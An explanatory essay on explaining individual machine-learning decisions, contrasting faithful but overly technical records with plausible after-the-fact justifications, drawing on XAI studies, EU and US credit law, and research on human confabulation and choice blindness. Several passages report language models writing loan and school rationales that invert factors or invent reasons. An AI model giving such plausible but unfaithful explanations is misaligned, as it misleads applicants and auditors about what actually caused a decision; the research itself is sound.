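# Explaining individual machine-learning decisions: technical overload and plausible after-the-fact justification

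## What it means to explain a single machine decision

Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) is the field of research that tries to give people reasons for what machine-learning systems do. Demand for it comes mainly from the use of such systems to make or advise on decisions about people, such as who gets credit, a job interview or early release from prison. Systems used this way normally produce only a score or a verdict, so a person or another program has to supply the reason afterwards, and that reason may not be the one that determined the result.

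One example of a machine decision is a refused loan application. The applicant asked to borrow 5,096 Deutschmarks over 48 months and had no more than 200 marks in a checking account. A model estimated a 70% chance that this person was a bad credit risk, and the application was refused because the limit was 25%. Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens (2026), in *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives*, took the application from a public collection of 1,000 German loan records from the 1970s and trained the model themselves. The applicant's details are real, but the refusal was a research exercise.

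### What the model consists of

The model is a random forest, a large collection of decision trees. Each tree sorts applications by a chain of yes-or-no questions (is the loan longer than a certain number of months? is there a savings account?) and ends in an estimate of risk. The forest combines these estimates. The questions and cut-off values were chosen by a training procedure, not a loan expert, because they separated good risks from bad in 800 past applications with known outcomes.

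The result is a trained model, a fixed calculation that uses numbers the procedure chose. A programmer could read all the code that runs the forest and find no line about 48-month loans, because the behaviour comes from the learned numbers. A forest of a few hundred trees holds many thousands of them. Neural networks, the kind of model behind chatbots and image recognition, are even harder to read. Their numbers, often billions of them, are weights on connections and don't form questions as a tree's do.

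The forest was right on 76% of 200 applications that were not used in training, and wrong on the other 24%. An explanation of the refusal describes how the forest reached its estimate of 70%, and that explanation can be completely accurate even if the estimate was a mistake.

People who ask for an explanation may want to know how a model behaves across all its inputs, or why it gave one output for one input. Understanding the model's overall behavior is called model-level interpretability. *Accountability of AI Under the Law* (Doshi-Velez, Kortz and colleagues, 2017) compares general explanations to explaining gravity, which one can do without mentioning any particular falling object. An explanation of a single output is a per-decision explanation, which the technical literature calls a local explanation.

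For a very simple model, the difference between explaining one decision and understanding the whole model hardly matters. The textbook chapter *Explainability* describes a scorecard that predicts whether a prisoner will re-offend by assigning a few points for age and past arrests. Anyone can work out a score by hand, so whoever understands the scorecard can explain every decision it produces. With a forest of decision trees, understanding one decision is not enough to understand the model. The length of the loan may be the main reason for one loan refusal and hardly matter in the next. Mittelstadt, Russell and Wachter (2019) warn in *Explaining Explanations in AI* that a local explanation covers only the part of the model around one decision and is no evidence that the rest deserves trust.

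### Four explanations of the same refusal

The most complete explanation is the full computational record, but hardly anyone could use it. It contains every question in every tree, this applicant's answer to each, and the arithmetic that turned the answers into 70%.

A feature attribution gives each item on the application (each "feature") a number for its contribution to the output. SHAP, the most widely used method, calculates this number by averaging the item's effect over all combinations of the other items. For this applicant, the three largest contributions came from loan length, checking account and credit history. The first two raised the predicted risk, and credit history lowered it.

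A counterfactual explanation describes what would have had to be different for the decision to change. Here it would give a loan length, in months, at which the predicted risk would have been below 25% with everything else the same. To find that length, someone has to run the forest again on copies of the application with different loan lengths.

A rationale is an explanation in ordinary sentences. Van den Bulck and colleagues gave the SHAP results and the applicant's details to Claude Sonnet 4.6, a language model from Anthropic, and asked for a short account addressed to the applicant. According to the resulting text, the main obstacle was the 48-month term, since approved applicants borrowed for around 18 months on average. The low checking balance came next, and the credit history had helped a little. The text ended with advice to ask for a much shorter loan, ideally closer to 18 months.

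The language model inferred that advice from the averages for approved applicants. It did not have the forest's prediction for the same person with an 18-month loan, so the advice is not a counterfactual, although it reads like one. The advice may well be good, but nobody checked it against the forest.

### Faithfulness and plausibility

Faithfulness is how well an explanation reflects what produced the output, and plausibility is how convincing the explanation is to a person. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish the two in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* after finding that researchers often conflated them, and note that an explanation can have either one without the other.

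The records label the applicant's credit history "critical/other credits", which sounds bad, but in the forest it counted in the applicant's favour, and over 40% of approved borrowers had the same label. The explanation "Your critical credit history helped you" is therefore faithful to the attribution but sounds absurd to most people, who would expect to read the false statement "Your critical credit history counted against you". Van den Bulck and colleagues call such statements plausible falsehoods. GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024 that they also tested, failed to describe the effect correctly every time a critical history or one of two other bad-sounding entries had helped an applicant.

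However, their measure was agreement with the SHAP values, which are themselves a summary of the forest. *Justifiability and AI* (Babic, Cohen and Savulescu, 2026) calls after-the-fact approximations of this kind rationalizations. *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (Pratama and Tseng, 2026) takes a milder view that fits the loan case better: an attribution is evidence about a model but not an exact record of it. Information about the forest can be lost in computing the attribution, and more can be lost in putting the attribution into a sentence.

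Jacovi and Goldberg want researchers to treat faithfulness as a matter of degree, because any explanation that simplifies the model's process loses information and will be off for some inputs. The useful question is then whether an explanation is faithful enough for a particular model and type of case. The thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still describes measuring faithfulness as an open problem, because researchers have only indirect tests, which rest on different assumptions and can give conflicting results.

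Asking people doesn't settle it either. The applicant can tell from the letter alone whether the reasons sound right, but would have to understand the forest already to tell whether they produced the forest's decision, and then wouldn't need the letter.

### Cause and justification

The cause of the refusal is whatever in the application and the forest pushed the estimate over 25%. A justification is an argument that the refusal was a good decision. Miller (2018) notes in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* that a justification need not describe how the decision was actually made. A justification given after the decision is a post-hoc justification, or informally a "backplanation", and it may or may not match the cause.

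Claude's rationale mixes a claim about what caused the decision with a justification for it in the same sentence. It tells the applicant that a low checking balance "signals limited financial cushion" and that this "raised concerns" about repayment. The claim that the balance pushed the risk upwards is causal, and the attribution supports it. The cushion and the concerns are a banker's reasons for thinking the pattern makes sense, and they are not part of the forest, which contains only cut-off values. Van den Bulck and colleagues still scored this rationale as fully faithful, because their measures covered the stated values, the direction of each effect and the order of importance, but not the reasons given to connect them.

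Justifications are also cheap, in the sense that the same facts can often support either verdict. A 48-month term exposes the lender for longer, which is a reason to refuse. It also keeps the monthly instalments low, which is a reason to approve. The *Explainability* chapter makes the same point about judges, who must justify their sentences in writing but could probably not say exactly how they weighed each piece of information. (People are generally unreliable witnesses to their own reasons.)

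Justification still has value, and Babic and colleagues argue that it is often what people should be asking for. If a hospital uses a model to allocate donor organs, patients and the public need morally persuasive reasons for how the organs are distributed, and an account of the model's inner workings would not supply them. Babic and colleagues add that doctors prescribed paracetamol for decades without fully knowing how it works; trials and regulators gave them grounds to trust it. This is a good argument about policies, but it helps less when a borrower suspects that the bank has recorded the wrong balance. The borrower needs to know what caused the decision, and even a sound justification of the bank's lending policy would not reveal that.

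### Who asks, and what for

Mittelstadt and colleagues write that the person affected wants to know whether the treatment was fair and what to do differently next time. Article 86 of the EU's AI Act provides a right to a "clear and meaningful explanation" of the part a high-risk system played in a decision, and credit scoring counts as high-risk. A counterfactual or a short rationale suits this reader best, as long as it is true.

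A loan officer who can overrule the model must instead decide when to distrust the score. An explanation helps if it exposes a bad reason for the score, but one that merely matches the officer's intuition can make the officer trust the score more than is justified.

Developers use explanation tools mostly for debugging, for example to check whether a model that predicts re-offending relies on the height of the accused. They can tolerate a lot of technical detail, and often find a messy explanation more useful than a tidy one.

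Auditors look for factors that should have played no part in a decision. Doshi-Velez and colleagues, writing about what the law requires of human decision-makers, reduce explanation to a few questions: what the main factors were, whether changing one of them would have changed the decision, and why two similar cases came out differently. An auditor can answer the second question by changing only a loan applicant's race and running the model again. The auditor does not need to know what Doshi-Velez and colleagues call the "flow of bits" through the system, and the lender does not need to reveal the model's internals.

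Whoever gives the explanation has purposes too. Miller observes that the explainer may want to win trust while the listener wants to understand, and that a less likely but more convincing explanation can then seem the better choice. In *How to Explain and Justify Almost Any Decision*, Zhou and Joachims consider a hostile case, in which a company under audit picks its explanations to defend a decision. A lender facing a complaint has a motive to do the same.

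### Too technical, or plausible and untrue

An explanation can be accurate but too technical to use. The computational record is the extreme case, but the attribution is nearly as hard to use, since an applicant cannot tell what a SHAP value of +0.135 means. Pratama and Tseng note that neither loan officers nor applicants read such lists of signed numbers. An explanation can also be easy to accept but unrelated to what produced the decision, like the story about the harmful credit history. Jacovi and Goldberg suspect that this is the worst case when a judge relies on the explanation.

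The natural way to reduce excess detail is to shorten the explanation and put it into plain words, but this can produce a plausible after-the-fact justification. Shortening means selecting. Miller stresses that people do this whenever they explain anything, picking one or two causes out of very many. In the loan case, 17 items went into the forest, three attributions went to the language model, and the rationale had to fit into 250 words. Such selection can be perfectly honest, but a readable account also has to be coherent, and its writer may fill the gaps with something that was never in the record.

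Sometimes an explanation adds only a small detail that is not in the model's calculation. *On the Importance and Evaluation of Narrativity in Natural Language AI Explanations* (Cedro and Martens, 2026) gives an example in which the model "starts by looking at" the loan amount, and then the applicant's age pulls the assessment back. The SHAP values behind this explanation are terms in a sum and have no order in time.

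Turning a model's attributions into prose sometimes changes their meaning. Pratama and Tseng gave a language model the top four factors for each applicant, which on average carried 72% of the attribution, so more than a quarter was left out before the model wrote anything. They then audited the rationale for an applicant who wanted to borrow a full year's income and whose predicted chance of default was 94%. The rationale omitted the size of the loan, which was by far the largest factor. It attributed the risk to the applicant's age, income and plan to fund a venture, although all three had lowered the predicted risk. This is one case from one small model, and Pratama and Tseng do not infer a failure rate from it.

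Van den Bulck and colleagues found the same thing happening more systematically in records of Portuguese school students, where a model assigned students to remedial classes if they were at risk of failing. For a third of the students, all three factors on the shortlist pointed towards passing, so none supported the verdict that the language models had to explain. Two models, both from the French company Mistral, presented good signs as bad ones. Students who had never failed a class read that "your record shows you've faced challenges in the past".

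Some models fill this gap with invented reasons far less often than others. Across all the decisions in that study, Claude Sonnet 4.6 presented 3% of favourable factors as reasons for the bad outcome, compared with 51 to 59% for the smaller models. However, the student who receives the letter sees neither the attribution nor the error rate of the model that wrote it.

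## Explanations that are accurate but too technical to use

In the talk *Do We Really Want Explainable AI?*, the computer scientist Edward A. Lee argues that even a complete and accurate record of a model's calculation is not an explanation.

### An explanation as a short algorithm

Lee starts from the idea that people who ask "why?" expect a series of deductions that begins with the facts of the case, follows accepted rules at each step and ends with the conclusion. This is almost the definition of an algorithm, which starts with input data, follows fixed rules and stops with an answer. A neural network runs on an ordinary computer, so in principle someone could write out everything it does as such a series. If an explanation needed only this structure, every model output would have a complete explanation.

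The problem is the length, and here Lee relies on Herbert Simon, who won the Nobel Prize in economics for work on how people and organisations make decisions. Economists had assumed that people choose whatever maximises their utility, a measure of how much they value an outcome. Simon objected that people can't do the necessary calculation, because they are unsure what each option will lead to, don't know all the options, and can't carry out very complex computations. He thought these limits tend to merge. In chess, for example, nothing is hidden or random, but players are still uncertain about the best move because they can't compute far enough ahead.

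Simon called theories that take such limits into account "bounded rationality". In the article *What Can Deep Neural Networks Teach Us About Embodied Bounded Rationality*, Lee (2022) estimates that people struggle with a few dozen steps, while computers have no difficulty with billions. Lee (2023), in the lecture slides *Deep Neural Networks, Explanations, and Rationality*, therefore defines an explanation as a short algorithm whose rules are socially agreed.

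The part about agreed rules matters as much as the part about length. Suppose the forest that refused the loan has 500 trees and asks ten questions in each. A patient applicant could read all 5,000 answers in an afternoon, and would still not know why the bank said no. Nobody has ever accepted the forest's cut-off values as reasons. "Your debts already take up most of your income" is a reason that lenders and borrowers both recognise. (Whether the forest used anything like it is another matter.)

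Lee's main example is a bank under a badly written law that demands "algorithmic transparency". The bank complies by letting each customer download a multi-gigabyte file with all the arithmetic behind the decision, but the customer cannot tell from the file whether the decision was justified. According to Lee, this surprises policymakers, who assume that at least the programmers must know how a decision came about, but Lee has written such programs and has no idea how they reach their decisions.

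Lee also borrows a comparison from the philosopher John Searle. If everything follows from the laws of physics, one could in principle explain the war in Ukraine by the interactions of protons and electrons. Such an account could be correct about every particle and still be useless to anyone who wants to know why the war began.

### How long the record would be

For a modern language model, a multi-gigabyte file is an underestimate. As a rule of thumb, a model performs about two operations (a multiplication and an addition) per parameter for every token it processes. The parameters are the model's learned numbers, and a token is a word or a piece of one. For a model that uses 100 billion parameters and a text of 500 tokens, about a page, this gives

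2 × 100 billion × 500 = 10¹⁴ operations.

A person who checked one operation per second, without sleeping, would need about 3.2 million years. At four bytes per result, a file of the results would be 400 terabytes.

If an explanation of the same output had fifty steps, which is at the upper end of what Lee thinks people can manage, each step would have to summarize two trillion operations. To shorten the record that much, the explainer has to describe the calculation in entirely different terms, because deleting the unimportant lines would not be enough. The new description may be wrong.

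Lee thinks neural networks resemble human intuition more than deliberate reasoning, so a short chain of deductions will often not describe how a network produced its output. Lee also predicts that a strict legal right to explanations would lead engineers to train machines to produce convincing ones for any decision.

A Cardiff University blog post, *AI regulation and the right to meaningful explanation. Pt 2* (2024), argues that a simplified explanation of a complex algorithm can be true even though nobody can follow all the algorithm's steps. A driver can truthfully say that the engine died because they forgot the clutch, without explaining the physics or chemistry. The ideal gas law ignores the size of molecules and the attraction between them, but engineers and scientists still use it to explain how gases behave. On this view, an omission is harmful only if it changes what someone would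 have to do to get a different result. If more work experience would have moved a job applicant up a ranking, then lack of experience is a good explanation of the low rank, even if it leaves out the signals between individual neurons in the model.

Searle's comparison fits this reply rather well. Historians can explain a war truthfully by describing governments, armies and treaties, without mentioning protons. The comparison therefore rules out only explanations at the wrong level of detail. But historians have a vocabulary that people have used and corrected for centuries. No comparable vocabulary exists yet for the inside of a large neural network, so whoever simplifies one has to show that nothing important was lost. The Cardiff post admits that simplifying methods sometimes leave out crucial details, and that it is reasonable to ask how anyone would notice.

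### Experiments on too much detail

Even a little technical detail is enough to cause problems. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments in which 3,800 people recruited online estimated apartment prices with the help of a model. The model was a linear regression, one of the simplest kinds, which multiplies each feature by a fixed amount and adds up the results. Some participants saw these amounts, such as $350,000 per bathroom, while others saw only the predicted price. The model used two features for some participants and eight for others. Everyone saw the same apartments and predictions, so differences in behaviour had to come from how the experimenters presented the model.

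People who could see inside the two-feature model were the best at guessing its predictions, an ability researchers call simulatability. But they followed its predictions no more closely than people who saw only the eight-feature model's output, although following the model would have improved their estimates.

The experimenters also deliberately included an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms, which the model priced far too high because it counted $350,000 per bathroom. Participants who could see that figure corrected the price less than those who saw no figures, even though it should have made the error easier to notice. A second experiment, with prices scaled down to typical American levels, gave the same result.

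Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the figures kept people from looking properly at the apartment. In the third experiment, participants estimated all the prices themselves before they heard of any model, and the harmful effect did not appear. In the fourth, half of the participants saw a red message pointing out the odd combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Visible figures again made people worse at correcting the model if they had not seen the message, but there was no significant difference among those who had.

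The experimenters attribute the effect to information overload. This is plausible for the eight-feature model with visible figures, which produced the worst results on several measures in the first two experiments. But the fourth experiment used only the two-feature model, and two multipliers are hardly an overload, so "distraction" may be a better word. The participants were also lay people working on one task with one kind of model, and professionals would probably cope better.

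In *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), Kaur, Nori and colleagues gave eleven professional data scientists a model that predicted income from US census data, along with one of two explanation tools. One was SHAP. The other drew charts of a generalized additive model, which adds up a separate curve for each feature, so people can see the whole model as a set of graphs. The experimenters had tampered with the data, for example by changing the age of one in ten high earners to 38, which made the predictions jump at that age.

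Four of the eleven noticed the jump. On average, participants found 2.5 of six problems but rated their understanding of the charts at 5.6 out of 7. One participant saw that being 38 seemed to raise income more than any other age, could not think of a reason, and still decided it "makes sense".

Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 people with machine-learning experience, all of whom had access to a tutorial. Only 5.6% could accurately describe the score in the charts that explained single predictions, and more than half did not understand it at all. For those who used SHAP, the score was the same kind of number as the +0.135 in the loan case.

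About half of the respondents saw charts in which the experimenters had rearranged the feature names so that the least important features seemed to matter most. These respondents were less confident in the model than those who saw correct charts, as they should have been, but they considered it just as ready for use. Respondents read the additive model's charts more accurately than the SHAP charts, and with less mental effort.

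Kaur, Conrad and colleagues later ran an experiment, reported in *Interpretability Gone Bad* (2024), to see whether Simon's theory could explain such results. They had 119 practitioners answer questions about a dataset and a model, some with interpretability tools and some without. Those who used static visual explanations spent about a fifth as much time on the task as the control group, and their answers were 17% less accurate. The researchers had hoped that interactive tools would make people think harder, but participants found that these tools took more effort to use and still settled for inaccurate answers.

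Kaur and colleagues explain this by what Simon called satisficing, which means accepting the first option that seems good enough. In their example, a model predicts that a 37-year-old Titanic passenger survived, and someone asks which change would reverse the prediction. Raising the age to 70 would not reverse it, because this passenger travelled first class, but it seems right because older passengers were less likely to survive. A chart of the effect of age makes this wrong answer easy to find and gives people little reason to keep looking.

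Lee describes a limit on how many steps people can follow, but these practitioners seem to have stopped well before they reached it, so a shorter explanation would not necessarily have helped them.

Some readers barely look at the explanation. Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, asked people to predict which Portuguese university students would drop out. Participants made a first choice, saw the system's suggestion, usually with an explanation, and then made a final choice. One explanation contained a hidden instruction to pick the wrong answer, and 87% of the participants who had passed an ordinary attention test missed it. In 45% of all cases, participants spent less than five seconds on the explanation.

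The 87% figure needs some caution. Spillner and colleagues concede that they hid the instruction too well. It also appeared in the easiest task, where participants had little reason to read on because the system's suggestion matched everyone's first choice. The quick participants were not careless. Final choices made in under two seconds were correct 75% of the time, compared with 67% for those that took more than twenty seconds.

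People may therefore be using their time sensibly when they skip the explanation of a suggestion they already agree with. Across the study, participants took only about half as long over their final choice when the suggestion matched their first one. But a person and a model can make the same mistake, and the person then has no particular reason to read an explanation that might reveal it.

### What the law asks for

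European law already rules out the bank's download link. An Austrian mobile phone operator refused a customer, known in the case as CK, a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. CK demanded the "meaningful information about the logic involved" that the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles people to in such cases. The dispute led to the Court of Justice of the European Union's 2025 judgment in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*.

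Dun & Bradstreet had given CK a score and told her that certain socio-demographic data had counted equally towards it. The Vienna court hearing the case saw clear signs that this information was false. The score CK received suggested very good credit, while the actual profiling had classed her as unable to afford €10 a month. An expert the court appointed wanted the company to hand over much more, including the mathematical formula, CK's value for each factor, and a list of scores the same rule had produced in the six months before and after hers. With these, CK could check whether the explanation was accurate.

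The Court of Justice held that CK had a genuine right to an explanation of how the mechanism worked and the result it produced in her case. The explanation must describe the procedure and principles "actually applied", and must be concise and intelligible. Neither a complex formula alone nor a detailed description of every step meets these requirements. The court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), suggests that it could be appropriate to tell people to what extent a change in their data would have led to a different result, which is close to a counterfactual explanation.

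The judgment therefore requires explanations to be both faithful and short, which is right but difficult. A person who receives a short explanation has little to check it against. If a company says the details are trade secrets, it must give them to the supervisory authority or a court, which then decides how much the person may see. The authority or court can at least compare the explanation with the underlying calculation.

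The GDPR right covers only decisions based solely on automated processing. Article 86 of the AI Act is broader in one respect, because it also covers decisions that people make based on a high-risk system's output. It was originally due to take effect on August 2, 2026. Shortly before that date, an amendment called the Digital Omnibus came into force and postponed the duties for high-risk systems, as the National Law Review reported in July 2026. The new dates are December 2, 2027 for one group of systems, which includes credit scoring, and August 2, 2028 for the other. Article 86 is in a separate chapter, so its own date seems to be unchanged. But the right exists only for high-risk systems, and if the rules that define them also start in December 2027, borrowers will get little use out of it before then.

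American lenders have had a more modest duty for decades. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, a lender that gives reasons for refusing credit must state the specific, principal ones. It cannot merely say that the applicant's score was too low. According to the official commentary on Regulation B, more than four reasons are unlikely to help the applicant, which is a rough practical version of Simon's point.

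The commentary also requires lenders to give the actual reasons for a refusal, such as the age of a car, even when an applicant may not see what they have to do with creditworthiness. This puts faithfulness before plausibility, but the result can be quite unhelpful, because the lender need not say how or why a factor counted against the applicant. A notice that read only "length of loan" could be accurate without telling the applicant what term would have been acceptable.

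In 2022 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the federal agency responsible for the rule, said in guidance that lenders must give specific reasons even when their algorithms are complex. A later administration can withdraw such guidance, but the duty comes from the statute and the regulation.

### Who can use the technical detail

A technical explanation that is useless to a borrower can be exactly what a developer needs. In *Beyond Technocratic XAI*, Dhar, Brandl and colleagues (2025) link this partly to what each audience already knows. Developers know a lot about models but often little about lending or medicine, while doctors and bankers are in the opposite position. Auditors are somewhere in between and may need to see both the model's behaviour and its inner workings.

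In the apartment experiments, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues could see that the model added $350,000 per bathroom. They knew from this that extra bathrooms would distort the model's predictions, so they designed the one-bedroom, three-bathroom apartment to have that effect. They note that this would have been harder with a model they could not see into. Participants were trying to price an apartment rather than find a weakness in the model, and seeing the same figure made them less likely to correct its error.

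Specialists also need help. *From Human Explanation to Model Interpretability* (2021) reports interviews in which ten machine-learning practitioners tried a technical explanation tool. Most of them could answer questions with it, but they struggled with background concepts such as prior class probabilities (how common each outcome is before one looks at the individual case). The researchers concluded that even experienced users need a well-designed tutorial. Training may not be enough, since the data scientists who missed the jump at age 38 also had a tutorial.

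Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest hiding a model's internals until someone asks for them, and having people make their own estimate before seeing the model's. They did not test hiding the internals, but their third experiment gives some support to having people estimate first. A bank that hid the internals by default would send the borrower a short letter and keep the full record for auditors, who could check the letter against it.

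## How people give reasons for their own choices

When a loan officer rather than a model refuses an application, neither the officer nor an auditor has a record of the calculation to check. People still answer readily when asked why they made a choice. Since the 1970s, psychologists have tested where these answers come from and how often they are right.

Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, argued that people know what they have decided but have little or no access to the process that led to it. To give a reason, they therefore do roughly what an outsider would do. They think of things that were present at the time, judge which would plausibly lead to such a choice, and report the best fit as if they had observed its effect. What seems plausible depends on common beliefs about causes. Some are explicit rules ("I stopped because the light changed"), and others are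 assumptions, such as that flowers please whoever receives them. If no such belief exists, a loose association between two ideas may be enough to make a reason seem plausible.

Nisbett and Wilson give the example of a guest who says they enjoyed a party because they liked the people there. The guest may only have asked why people in general enjoy parties, and then checked that none of their worst enemies had come. That check uses private knowledge, which gives the guest a small advantage over a stranger. But the guest has not observed what made the party enjoyable, although it may feel that way.

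A reason someone finds this way is a post-hoc justification. It can easily be true, because common beliefs about causes are often correct.

### Causes that people miss

In Nisbett and Wilson's best-known experiment, presented as a consumer survey, 52 passers-by said which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. They chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and nearly everyone denied it when the interviewer suggested it. Unlike knit or weave, position on a table does not seem a sensible reason for liking a pair of stockings.

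The experimenters discovered the effect of position by accident, while trying to influence people with the smell of the garments. They were not sure why position mattered, but suggested that shoppers may wait to choose until they have seen everything. They also conceded that some people may have denied the effect to avoid looking foolish.

That is less likely in another of their experiments, in which 81 students memorised pairs of words and later had to name a detergent, among other things. Students who had learned the pair "ocean-moon" were more likely to say "Tide". Across eight such pairs, learning the pair raised the frequency of the expected answer from 10% to 20%. The students could remember nearly all the pairs but almost never gave them as a reason. They said instead that Tide was the best-known brand, or that their mother used it.

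Nisbett and Wilson also discuss a 1931 experiment by the psychologist Norman Maier, who hung two cords from a ceiling and asked people to tie the ends together. The cords were too far apart for anyone to hold one and reach the other. The hardest solution was to tie a weight to one cord and swing it like a pendulum. When people had been stuck for several minutes, Maier casually set a cord moving, and they typically found the solution within 45 seconds. Fewer than a third mentioned this hint, even after persistent questioning. Some had also seen Maier twirl a weight on a cord, a hint he had found useless. All of them said that the twirling weight had helped them and that the moving cord had not.

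People also report influences that had no effect. In one test, 152 students read a scene from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run* in which a drunk mother accidentally lets her baby drown. Some copies left out a description of the baby's messy crib. The cut made no detectable difference to how moving readers found the scene, but 86% of those who had read the description said it had added to the impact.

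These experiments are weak evidence of how often people are wrong in everyday life, because Nisbett and Wilson deliberately looked for situations in which they expected errors. They add that they were not very good at finding such situations, since their own guesses about what would influence people were no more accurate than the participants' reports.

### Strangers give the same reasons

If people find their reasons by consulting common beliefs, a stranger with the same beliefs should give the same reasons. Nisbett and Nancy Bellows tested this by having women read a long application for a job as a counsellor in a crisis centre. Five facts differed between versions of the application, including whether the applicant was attractive, had excellent grades or had spilled coffee over the interviewer's desk. The readers judged the applicant and then rated how much each fact had influenced each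 judgement. Other people, the observers, never saw the application and only answered general questions, such as how much a person's attractiveness would affect their liking for that person.

The experimenters could calculate the real effect of each fact by comparing the versions. In the table, a correlation of 1 means a perfect match and 0 means no relation.

| Judgement of the applicant | Readers' reports compared with real effects | Readers' reports compared with observers' guesses |
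|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| Sympathy for clients | 0.14 | 0.84 |
| Flexibility | 0.11 | 0.77 |
| How much the reader liked her | −0.31 | 0.89 |

Readers' reports of what influenced their judgements were right for intelligence, where most people share a fairly accurate idea of what counts as evidence. Their reports on the other three judgements were close to worthless, but still agreed closely with those of people who had read nothing. Nisbett and Wilson conclude that an accurate report is evidence of introspection only if it is more accurate than an observer's guess.

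This is the best evidence for their theory, but it is weaker than it looks. Critics soon reanalysed the data and found clear signs that readers had some access to their own mental processes. They also objected that Nisbett and Wilson had never defined the processes that people supposedly can't report on. The correlations compare group averages, so they cannot show whether a particular reader who blamed the coffee was right about herself. Each reader saw only one version of the application, so she could not have observed the difference between versions that the experimenters were measuring.

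### Split-brain patients

Experimenters can sometimes get a person to act on information that the speaking part of the brain never received. Surgeons have treated some cases of severe epilepsy by cutting the bundle of nerve fibres that connects the two halves of the brain. Afterwards, a picture shown briefly on the left side of the patient's view reaches only the right half of the brain, while speech usually depends on the left half.

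In *The Integrated Mind* (1978), the neuroscientists Michael Gazzaniga and Joseph LeDoux describe a split-brain patient known as P.S. They showed a chicken claw to the left half of his brain and a snowy scene to the right half, then asked him to point to related pictures. His right hand, which the left half controls, chose a chicken, and his left hand chose a shovel. The shovel went with the snow, but the half of his brain that could speak had not seen the snowy scene. P.S. explained without hesitation that the claw went with the chicken, and that you need a shovel to clean out the chicken shed.

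Gazzaniga thinks a system in the left half of the brain produces such explanations, and he later named it "the interpreter". The case is impressive because the experimenters knew exactly what each half had seen. However, only a handful of patients have taken such tests, and all had serious epilepsy before the operation. The tests show that someone can sincerely give a fluent reason without access to the cause, but not how often this happens in an intact brain, where the two halves share information.

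### Swapped photographs

Nisbett and Wilson's methods worked on groups and could rarely show that one person's reason was false. In *How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know*, Hall, Johansson and colleagues (2006) complained that no experimental research programme had continued Nisbett and Wilson's work, although the original article was perhaps the most cited in its field. Hall and Johansson's team had developed a method to remedy this, in which the experimenter secretly gives people something they did not choose and asks why they chose it.

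In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked them to point to the more attractive face in each pair. On some trials, the experimenter then slid the chosen photograph across the table and asked the participant why they had chosen it. On three of these trials, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the other photograph instead.

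The participants noticed 46 of 354 swaps (13%) immediately. Including cases where they said afterwards that something had seemed wrong, the detection rate was at most 26%. More time helped somewhat, but even with unlimited time to look at two quite dissimilar faces, people immediately noticed no more than 27% of the swaps. Johansson and colleagues call this failure "choice blindness".

The researchers then compared the reasons people gave for real and swapped choices. Raters scored each statement for emotion, detail and certainty without knowing which kind of choice it explained. The researchers found no difference between the two sets on any of these scores, and the statements were about equally long. The scores were near the middle of the scale, so the similarity can't simply be due to participants having nothing to say.

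A few statements were certainly not true accounts of the choice, because they mentioned features that only the swapped face had. Someone who had picked a blonde woman might say they chose the face for its dark hair. Other statements fitted only the original choice, as when a participant who was now looking at a solemn face praised the woman's smile, so the original face still influenced some of the explanations. Many statements were too general to tie to either face.

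Johansson and colleagues mention the radical interpretation that people also make up their reasons for ordinary choices, and that truthful reports are the exception that needs proof. The experiment doesn't establish this, because true and invented accounts can sound alike. This similarity also means that a listener can't rely on emotion, detail or certainty to tell them apart.

### Defending the opposite opinion

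People may not care much which of two strangers is prettier, so Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012) tried the method on moral opinions in *Lifting the Veil of Morality*. They asked 160 people in a park to rate their agreement with 12 statements on a scale from 1 to 9. Half of the participants rated abstract principles, and the rest rated statements about issues then in the Swedish news, such as whether the government should monitor email to fight crime and terrorism.

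A lightly glued strip of paper covered part of the first page. When participants turned the page over the back of the clipboard, the strip stuck to the clipboard and exposed different wording underneath. Someone who had strongly agreed that the state should forbid email surveillance now found their mark next to a statement that the state should permit it. The experimenter asked participants to read out and explain their answers, including two that the strip had reversed.

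Participants corrected a little under half of the reversed statements, mostly on the spot. Those who did said they must have misread the question or marked the wrong end of the scale. But 69% accepted at least one of the two reversals, and all three independent raters judged that 53% argued unequivocally for the opposite of their original view. The raters also estimated people's answers from their arguments, and these estimates matched the marks on the page at least as well for reversed answers (a correlation of 0.71) as for real ones (0.59).

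People were more likely to correct a reversal the further their answer was from neutral, but they still missed almost a third of the reversals of answers at the ends of the scale. People who said they held strong moral opinions in general were no better at catching reversals than others.

In *How the Polls Can Be Both Spot On and Dead Wrong*, Hall, Strandberg and colleagues (2013) describe an experiment from the 2010 Swedish election campaign in which they altered voters' whole political profiles. Voters answered 12 questions on which the left-wing and right-wing coalitions disagreed. The experimenter secretly filled in a second form that favoured the other side, stuck it over the original and asked 113 of the voters to explain some of the answers. These voters corrected only 22% of the altered answers they had to explain. When the experimenter added up the results, 92% accepted a total that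 put them in the opposite camp to the one they had started in.

Their voting intentions changed too. A tenth switched from one coalition to the other, and another 19% went from a definite preference to undecided. Intentions hardly changed in a control group whose answers the experimenters had not altered. Hall and colleagues report that 48% were open to changing sides, but this includes the 12% who were undecided both before and after, so it overstates the trick's effect.

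An attempt to repeat this in Argentina was only partly successful. *A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions* (Rieznik, Moscovich and colleagues, 2017) tested 56 people in Buenos Aires shortly before the 2015 presidential election. They noticed 40% of the altered answers, and none of them changed their vote. In an online version, nearly 2,500 people saw altered answers and missed 55% of them. About 5% changed their voting intention, which was not significantly more than the 3.9% in a control group. In *Depolarizing American voters*, by contrast, false feedback on their answers made people in the United States see themselves as more open to rival candidates, at least for the moment.

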